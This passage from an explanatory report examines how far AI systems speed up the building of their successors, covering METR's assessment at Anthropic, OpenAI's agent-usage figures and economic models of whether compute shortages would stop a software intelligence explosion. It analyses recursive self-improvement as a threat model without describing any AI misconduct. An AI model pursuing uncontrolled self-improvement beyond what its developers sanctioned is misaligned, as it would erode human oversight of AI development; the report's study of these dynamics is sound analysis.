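where λ is the share within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose people would pick 63% of all the apples for $100,000. The agent can reach only 30% of the apples, but it finds those ten times as fast per dollar. For $10,000, the agent picks 19% of all the apples and people pick 10%. For $50,000, the agent picks 30% and people pick 39%. They pick the same number at about $34,000, which is the expenditure horizon. Spending another $34,000 on the agent would add only 1% of all the apples. The best plan is to stop the agent at about $13,500 and spend the rest on people, who find more apples per dollar from then on.

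The model predicts that each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, which then returns to the human pace until stronger agents arrive. If so, many forecasts are wrong to assume that agents permanently multiply the speed of research. Cunningham and Shetty add that real progress would look smoother, since new AI models appear often and human discoveries open up new easy gains. They also describe how progress could accelerate. If enough improvements to AI are easy to find, each generation of agents could expand what the next can discover by more than the previous generation did.

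METR's experiment fits part of this, since gains per dollar fell as the agents spent more. But the newer models kept gaining roughly the same amount with each doubling of their spending, well into the thousands of dollars, so the experiment doesn't show a firm limit on gains. Cunningham and Shetty had also guessed too high in April, putting an agent's worth at a week of human work in one passage and a month in another.

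A low apple is an improvement the agent can make, whether or not people find it easy. Cunningham and Shetty expect few of them in pretraining, because testing whether a change works at scale takes a long and expensive run. Prompts and the software around a model should have more, since an agent can test a change to them in minutes.

### Has discovery sped up?

If agents were finding many improvements, public records should be falling faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, looked for such changes. The clearest were in software security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025, and AI had found at least 18 of them. Mathematics had probably sped up too. Algorithms had not, at least not clearly:

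| Record | Recent progress | AI's part by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Regular gains since September 2025 | Five contributions, a small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun (training an image classifier) | Latest accepted record about 23% faster | Set that record |
| Hutter Prize (compressing Wikipedia) | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi (optimization software) | 13%, 9%, 13% and 0.6% faster in four yearly releases | None credited |
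| MIPLIB (a library of optimization problems) | Steady, busiest in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish (chess) | About 50 Elo points a year | One patch, which made it 0.6% faster |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 2.3713 in 2024 | None |

METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported that even cheap AI searches could beat the best known solutions. It suggested that people may have spent much more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, that optimization may be harder for language models, and that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

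The last row of the table was out of date within two months. Between 1990 and 2024, people lowered the exponent by 0.004. OpenAI's model then lowered it by 0.121, about 29 times as much, and the November proof means that it cannot be lowered further. This result and the 3-SAT algorithm both came from unreleased models, which makes it more plausible that AI can do more than public records show.

These results don't fit Cunningham and Shetty's assumption that people can eventually find every improvement, while agents can find only the easier ones. Matrix multiplication had been an open problem for 57 years, and the best theorists had barely improved the record since 1990. An expenditure horizon makes little sense for this problem, because no known sum of money would have bought the same improvement from people. METR had foreseen that the measure would stop working once agents no longer fell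 behind people at large budgets.

Machines have already surpassed people on some famous, precisely stated problems. The new results are much weaker evidence about the other six records, and about how much computing more accurate prediction takes. OpenAI could check its 3-SAT proof in a day, and the proof holds for inputs of every size. But a training method that works in a two-minute speedrun may fail in a large model, and METR notes that testing it there can take millions of dollars of computing.

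## How much do AI systems now speed up the building of their successors?

Finding a better algorithm is only part of building a new model. Researchers also have to turn the idea into code, test it in larger and larger experiments, combine it with other changes and monitor the final training run. AI now does a lot of this work at the leading companies. The most thorough outside investigation, by METR, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can check some of the evidence that the pace has doubled, but very little of the evidence that AI is the main cause.

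### What the agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides AI research into six phases, using a scheme from Epoch AI. Researchers decide what to work on, design experiments, build code and datasets, run the training and tests, analyze the results, and communicate them. A failure in one phase can spoil the others. For instance, a bug in the code can make a good idea look useless.

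In January 2026 OpenAI's agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more in every phase of the work, especially giving technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance dropped at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People set the priorities, judged which results were worth pursuing and decided what to scale up.

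The agents' total running time passed the researchers' working time in June. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. A follow-up report from November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, puts the median at $2,400 a day. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that would pay two people for an eight-hour day. But these figures measure only how much OpenAI uses its agents, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.

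### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI's November report comes closer to measuring useful work. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The September report explains how OpenAI made its earlier estimates of this kind. An AI classifier reads the agents' sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with unclear outcomes. So the "two to four hours" is an AI's estimate rather than a measured time.

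Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they now delegate harder work than they did in March, the agents have improved by more than the doubling suggests. If they keep the tasks they expect agents to fail, 46% overestimates the share of all research work that agents could do.

Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 46%, the task takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours of the researcher's time on average, a speedup of 1.4 times. At 79% the speedup is about 2.7 times, and at 25% it is only 1.1 times. (In practice a failed attempt may still be partly useful, and a researcher can run several agents at once.)

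In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

### Eight times as much code

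Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware, and the typical engineer there merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic also gives each new model a piece of training code and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The models improved a lot, but code that can be made 52 times as fast was very inefficient to begin with. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the inefficiency, Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5%.

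Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Engineers may write longer programs than they need, or tools they wouldn't have bothered with before. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that eight times as much code still implies more than twice as much research value from researchers. His colleagues disagreed. The inference could fail if, for example, researchers produce code with little research value because working with AI is fun.

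Kwa's estimate was compatible with Anthropic's statement at the time that AI's effect on its overall research progress was "well short of" a doubling. Research also depends on computing power, so Kwa guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, surveys and spending on agents, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models.

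The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If they used to gain 10 points a year, they now gain about 19:

| Basis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate when it released Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
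| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from new models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. The choice of method affects the estimate more. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, which is wider than the statistical interval around the main estimate. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

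The index may also measure real progress poorly. It covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train a model on. METR adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Some of the older tests no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete evaluations were beginning to "saturate" (Benzinga, 2026). METR reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

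Still, several estimates have moved in the same direction. In August, Anthropic didn't yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated that the speedup was at least 1.5 times as of the release of Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. A doubling by October is therefore plausible, though the data also fit a much smaller speedup.

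### Why METR credits AI, and what Anthropic redacted

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suspicion that large-scale reinforcement learning started it.

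AI contributes mostly as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions play a small role so far, although there are signs that this will change soon. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A researcher therefore still has to be involved in the most important steps, even if an agent writes all the code.

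METR's reasons for the 80% are mostly secret. In exchange for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

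Despite the redactions, outsiders can fit their own trends to the index scores, which are public. For the 80%, they have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. METR warns that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. The hidden evidence might make METR's case stronger than it looks from outside, but for readers of the public report, the 80% is best treated as an informed opinion.

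The cause has practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI and not to more computing or other inputs. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.)

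### Did extra research compute do much of it?

METR ruled out faster growth of training compute, but research compute, the computing used for experiments, is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. If agents help a team prepare twice as many ideas for testing, the team needs twice as many experiments to find out which ones work. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

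pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes the company's researchers 4 times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also grows fourfold, progress becomes 4 times as fast. Each input's exponent is then its share of the credit, 55% for the AI-assisted labor and 45% for the additional compute. Tadepalli divides METR's 80% in the same proportion, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct help and 36% to additional research compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

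A company should increase research compute in step with productivity only if each additional chip costs it the same as the last one. Tadepalli concedes that this assumption is probably false, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model. Anthropic can get more research compute only by buying it in a tight market or taking it from training and customers.

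We can test how much depends on this assumption. Let the company add research compute until one more unit costs as much as the progress it brings is worth, and let that cost rise by a fixed percentage each time research compute doubles. If the researchers become 4 times as productive, the formula gives:

| Rise in the cost of one more unit, per doubling | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the acceleration | Research compute's share |
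|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 44% | 36% |
| 15% | 2.8 times | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 2 times | 57% | 23% |
| 150% | 1.5 times | 64% | 16% |

Tadepalli's main result, that AI's share is below half, depends on costs rising by less than about 15% per doubling. They may well rise faster. Renting AI chips became more expensive in early 2026, although that reflects demand from the whole industry rather than one company's expansion. But research compute still has a substantial share even when costs rise steeply.

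An episode at OpenAI makes it less likely that Anthropic was simply unable to move its chips to research fast enough. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of security concerns. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. However, the episode doesn't show how easily a company can take chips away from paying customers.

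A bigger gap in the argument is that research compute was already growing before October 2025 and contributing to the earlier pace, so only faster growth in compute can explain an acceleration. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, but that average doesn't show whether growth sped up in the last year or how much of the money went to research. Tadepalli infers the additional research compute from the company's incentives. METR saw some of the internal figures, but its reasoning is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether the 80% already allows for this.

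Even if Tadepalli's numbers are right, Anthropic may have added the compute because AI made it more worthwhile to run so many more experiments. In that sense, AI would have caused the whole 80%. The 44% is closer to what AI would have contributed if research compute had followed its earlier trend, so it is more useful to anyone considering a limit on research compute. Tadepalli thinks the result favors such limits.

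### Twelve times as productive?

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR calls these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain for the company.

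Such answers may be unreliable. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without, in random order. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. In February 2026, METR reported that tasks in a later study took 18% less time with AI for programmers returning from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result clearly differs from zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the selection of programmers and tasks distorted the later results. For example, the study would miss the people who gain most from AI if they refused to work without it.

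AI tools have improved enormously since then, so these results don't show that Anthropic's staff gain little from them. But skilled people can, as the results show, be wrong even about whether the tools speed up or slow down their work.

It is also unclear what "12 times as productive" means. A researcher who used to make one chart a week and now makes twelve is 12 times as productive by number of charts, but the extra eleven may be worth very little. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked about the speed of work separately from its value. METR found that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions of this kind accurately. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report raised similar objections to a staff survey in the report, and also criticized the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions.

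Even a correct answer about how much AI speeds up one activity can overstate the speedup for the whole job. If a researcher spends half the week on code and AI makes that half 12 times as fast, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 weeks, so the researcher is less than twice as productive overall. OpenAI expects this problem to grow, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

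Outside estimates from earlier in 2026 were much lower than the staff's. *My picture of the present in AI*, from just before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. Anthropic's survey for Mythos gave four times. Redwood Research doubted this figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and asked Anthropic to define precisely what it measured and to let a third party survey the staff.

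Cotra offers the best argument for taking the twelvefold figure seriously, which is that a doubling of overall progress requires a gain of roughly that size:

1. Models improve through both training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster than before, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms take both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and research compute stays on its old path, labor has to grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
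3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary gain may be about 10 times.

Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain would mean researchers doing everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

Cotra's result is close to what the staff reported, but it also depends on how research compute grew. If research compute grew in step with labor, as Tadepalli argues, the second step doesn't require squaring. Labor would then have to grow only 2 to 3 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and the staff's estimate could be several times too high.

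## Would a shortage of hardware stop AI from improving its own algorithms?

Nobody knows, and the only direct estimates conflict. The answer depends on how large the experiments behind better algorithms have to be. If AI systems could do all the work of a research team while the number of chips stayed fixed, research labor would become almost unlimited, but the systems would still need chips to test their ideas. Algorithmic progress could keep accelerating if small experiments are enough, but its pace would soon stop rising if the important ones have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

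### Good's argument and what it leaves out

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) counts any such loop as recursive self-improvement, even if the gains soon stop. The gains could stop if each generation improved on the last by less and less, or if the machines ran short of something other than intelligence.

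Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked in 2010 whether hardware or software would be the last obstacle to human-level AI. If it was software, chips would already be cheap and plentiful when the first such program worked, so its developer could run a huge number of copies at once. If it was hardware, progress would depend on how fast factories could make chips.

The leading companies now look closer to the first case. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens for a day's worth of research, so the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainty. The leading companies employ thousands. (The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much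 to run as today's models.)

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for Forethought that better software could then make AI progress faster and faster without additional hardware. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

### What a thousandfold increase in labor achieves

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. A common one, with a constant elasticity of substitution, is

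research output = (0.55 × labor^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The shares of 0.55 and 0.45 come from Greenblatt's formula, which is the special case where σ is 1. Labor and compute both start at 1.

Suppose labor rises to 1,000 and research compute stays at 1. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5, and output rises to (0.55 × 31.6 + 0.45)² ≈ 320. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and output rises only to 1 / (0.55/1,000 + 0.45) ≈ 2.2.

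| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 times the output | 320 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 45 times | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 3.1 times | 14 times | 54 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 5.6 times | 6.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |

When the elasticity is below 1, adding labor cannot raise output past a certain ceiling. But with ten times the labor, the most extreme rows are still only a factor of 2.4 apart, so a modest acceleration of research, like the recent one at Anthropic, is weak evidence about which row is right.

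### Ideas that get harder to find

The table shows a single jump in the pace of research. Whether progress keeps accelerating after that also depends on how quickly researchers use up the easy ideas. The usual model is

yearly gain in A ∝ R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. A λ below 1 means that people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and a β above 0 means that ideas get harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once.

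If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The effect on progress depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress speeds up if r is 1.5, because each doubling of efficiency leads to one and a half more, but slows down if r is 0.5, because each leads to only half a doubling.

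This reasoning treats labor as the only input. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what changes when research also needs a fixed amount of compute:

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labor's share is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Each discovery makes further proportional gains easier |

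They find the last condition fairly implausible because, if it held, human researchers with a fixed number of chips could set off an explosion without help from AI.

For three fields of AI, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If labor were the only input, those values would be high enough for progress to accelerate. Better software now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, and with average values for λ and β, each further doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After a year and a half, the pace would be ten times today's. But if the elasticity is 1 and labor's share is 0.55, r must be multiplied by 0.55, which gives 0.66 to 1.05, and only the highest estimate is above the threshold of 1. With the same averages for λ and β, each doubling would take about 18% longer than the last, after an initial jump.

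The estimates of r are also uncertain. Their 90% intervals reach as low as 0.4 and as high as 3.2. The average λ used in the calculation is 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, while standard models assume a λ of at most 1. Chan and colleagues warn that computing grew quickly throughout the period, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would raise r.

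### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on four developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. When that happens, a company that can easily replace workers with computing will spend a growing share of its money on computing, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will spend a growing share on wages.

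The four companies' spending shifted toward computing. The first version of the analysis counts plain operations, and by that measure computing became cheaper relative to labor. The shift therefore suggests that computing easily replaces labor. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

The second version counts experiments about as large as the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than operations got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The same shift in spending now suggests that the companies had to pay more for something labor couldn't replace. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the result is consistent with zero, which would mean that adding labor without adding large experiments produces no progress.

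Neither number is reliable. There are only 27 yearly observations, the headcounts include staff who do no research, and much of the wage data comes from job advertisements and similar sources. In one robustness check, a different way of pricing computing lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1.

The most serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu assume research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of possible large experiments the same in every year, so the second estimate reflects only changes in headcount. An Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in the same year puts experiments at 90% of research and development compute and final training runs at 10%, though the two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio would distort the results if the true ratio changed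 over the years, but not if it stayed constant.

Later work hasn't settled the question. In an online discussion of the study, Whitfill conceded that the first estimate is wrong if better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, because the analysis then understates how far the price of computing fell. By the study's equations, correcting this would lower the estimate from 2.58 but leave it above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, but that figure describes how research tasks depend on each other, and the model leaves out computing for experiments.

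In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists survey the evidence. They list no newer estimate and call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

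### The feedback loop as a formula

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the whole production function. They represent AI development as a set of loops:

- **Past algorithms affect new ones.** Earlier discoveries can make the next ones easier or, more often, harder.
- **Better algorithms make more capable AI, which finds better algorithms.** This is the core loop.
- **More capable AI earns money**, which pays for chips and data. This loop is slower, and it drops out if the number of chips is fixed.

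Progress accelerates by itself, without more people or chips, if

[ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1%. A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, R is research effort, and C is the AI's capability.

**The first term, in brackets, is the return to research**, written as r in the previous model. Diminishing returns make it smaller. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the data used, efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, which gives a value of 1.

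**The second term is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.** It is the least certain of the three. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower it, because smarter AI adds little if its ideas have to wait to be tested.

**The third term is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.** The best estimate is that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or an elasticity of 6.5 in the paper's units.

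The condition therefore requires a second term above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview and spread it over 16 index points, the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. Since this is below 15% and the fourfold figure is probably too high, they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

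A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, the product of the three terms is about 0.56, so if the numbers of people and chips kept growing at their usual rates, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. If those numbers stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

The conclusion is fragile, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. With research effort tripling each year in every case, other published rates give very different thresholds:

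| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% per point is already enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The model doesn't include a shortage of chips for experiments, which would presumably make explosions rarer.

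The second term may also have grown since the calculation, because the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. The staff's answers are unreliable, but the loop would have reached the 15% threshold if they were right, if labor's share of research is 0.55, and if the two models were no more than about 2.5 index points apart. Two of the economists write in a note for METR that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

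### Where the loop could break

Even a loop that passes the threshold could stop accelerating later. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", since AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. If AI makes half of the training work 100 times as efficient, overall efficiency still doesn't quite double, because the other half takes as much computing as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement, such as code that already runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed and can become at most twice as fast.

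The missing input could be human labor, if AI can't judge which problems are worth pursuing. It could also be data, since Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own practice problems and check the answers, but biology may need slow and expensive laboratory work. AI systems that do research also need chips, and if the number of chips is fixed, running more of these systems leaves fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

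### The case that chips will bind

Machine learning researchers often can't tell whether a change to an algorithm will help until they train a model with it, even if they have unlimited time to think. As the easy ideas run out, each success takes more experiments. With a fixed number of chips, progress would slow down however clever the researchers were.

Researchers at Epoch AI quantified this argument using the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. They calculated that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. The table above gives a ceiling of 6.4 times today's pace at that elasticity.

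Factories are a poor model of AI laboratories, but there is also evidence from AI research itself. The transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so a team limited to small models could have missed most of it. More generally, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm.

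A second problem is that developers also need large training runs to use gains of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is the smaller of T × A and T × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until the developer adds chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found so many algorithms for large models because their budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that improve small runs.

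### The case that it will not

Davidson wrote the most detailed reply to the compute objection, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His best argument is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the number of chips, and better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so research output doubles whether or not one input can replace the other.

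In the discussion of the 2025 study, Whitfill accepted the main point of this argument, that an explosion follows at any elasticity if efficiency improves fast enough both for running experiments and for running AI researchers. But the argument fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. A developer that uses every gain in efficiency to train a better model makes its large experiments more demanding at the same rate, so it can't run any more of them than before.

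Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If large experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is decent evidence against a strict limit. However, the number of researchers also grew enormously in those years, which could have made up for the shortage.

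The objection is weaker still because most of the 2026 Claude models came from fairly small training runs. With a third of the chips it had at the end of 2025, Anthropic could carry out about 40 runs a year of 10^26 FLOP each, or 4,000 experiments at a hundredth of that size. That would still limit millions of automated researchers, but much less than if each final training run occupied all of Anthropic's chips for months.

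More labor could also make each experiment more useful. Forethought lists several ways to do this:

- **Smaller experiments.** Researchers could learn to predict large runs from small ones, as the Delphi team did, though predicting the effect of a new training recipe is harder.
- **Better choices.** AI could plan tests more carefully, drop bad ideas before testing them, and stop failing runs early.
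- **More efficient code.** AI could speed up the software that experiments run on, though Claude's gains have been much smaller on code that experts had already tuned.
- **Other routes.** Some improvements need little computing to test, such as better software around a finished model.

Reasoning can sometimes improve algorithms without any experiments, as it did for 3-SAT and matrix multiplication, but neither result has noticeably reduced the computation that neural networks need so far.

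Davidson also rejects the comparison with manufacturing. It rests on studies in which the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, while a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best in the company. Davidson finds it implausible that progress would be limited to less than 10 times today's pace with unlimited superhuman researchers, and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

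Davidson argues that at those values, a shortage of chips would matter little until labor had grown about 100,000-fold. That seems too optimistic. In the table above, lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.83 cuts the effect of a thousandfold increase in labor from 45 times to 14. Davidson also thinks that returns to research are comfortably high enough for an explosion at an elasticity of exactly 1. But with a labor share of 0.55, only the highest of the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite is high enough.

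Overall, Davidson puts the chance of an explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware, at 10 to 40%. So even a leading critic of the compute objection thinks an explosion this large probably won't happen.

### More researchers don't shorten an experiment

Time is a separate limit, because each adjustment of the parameters in a training run depends on the one before it. More chips allow more runs at once, but beyond some point they can't make a single run finish sooner. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models leave out this limit and therefore imply that enough researchers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes.

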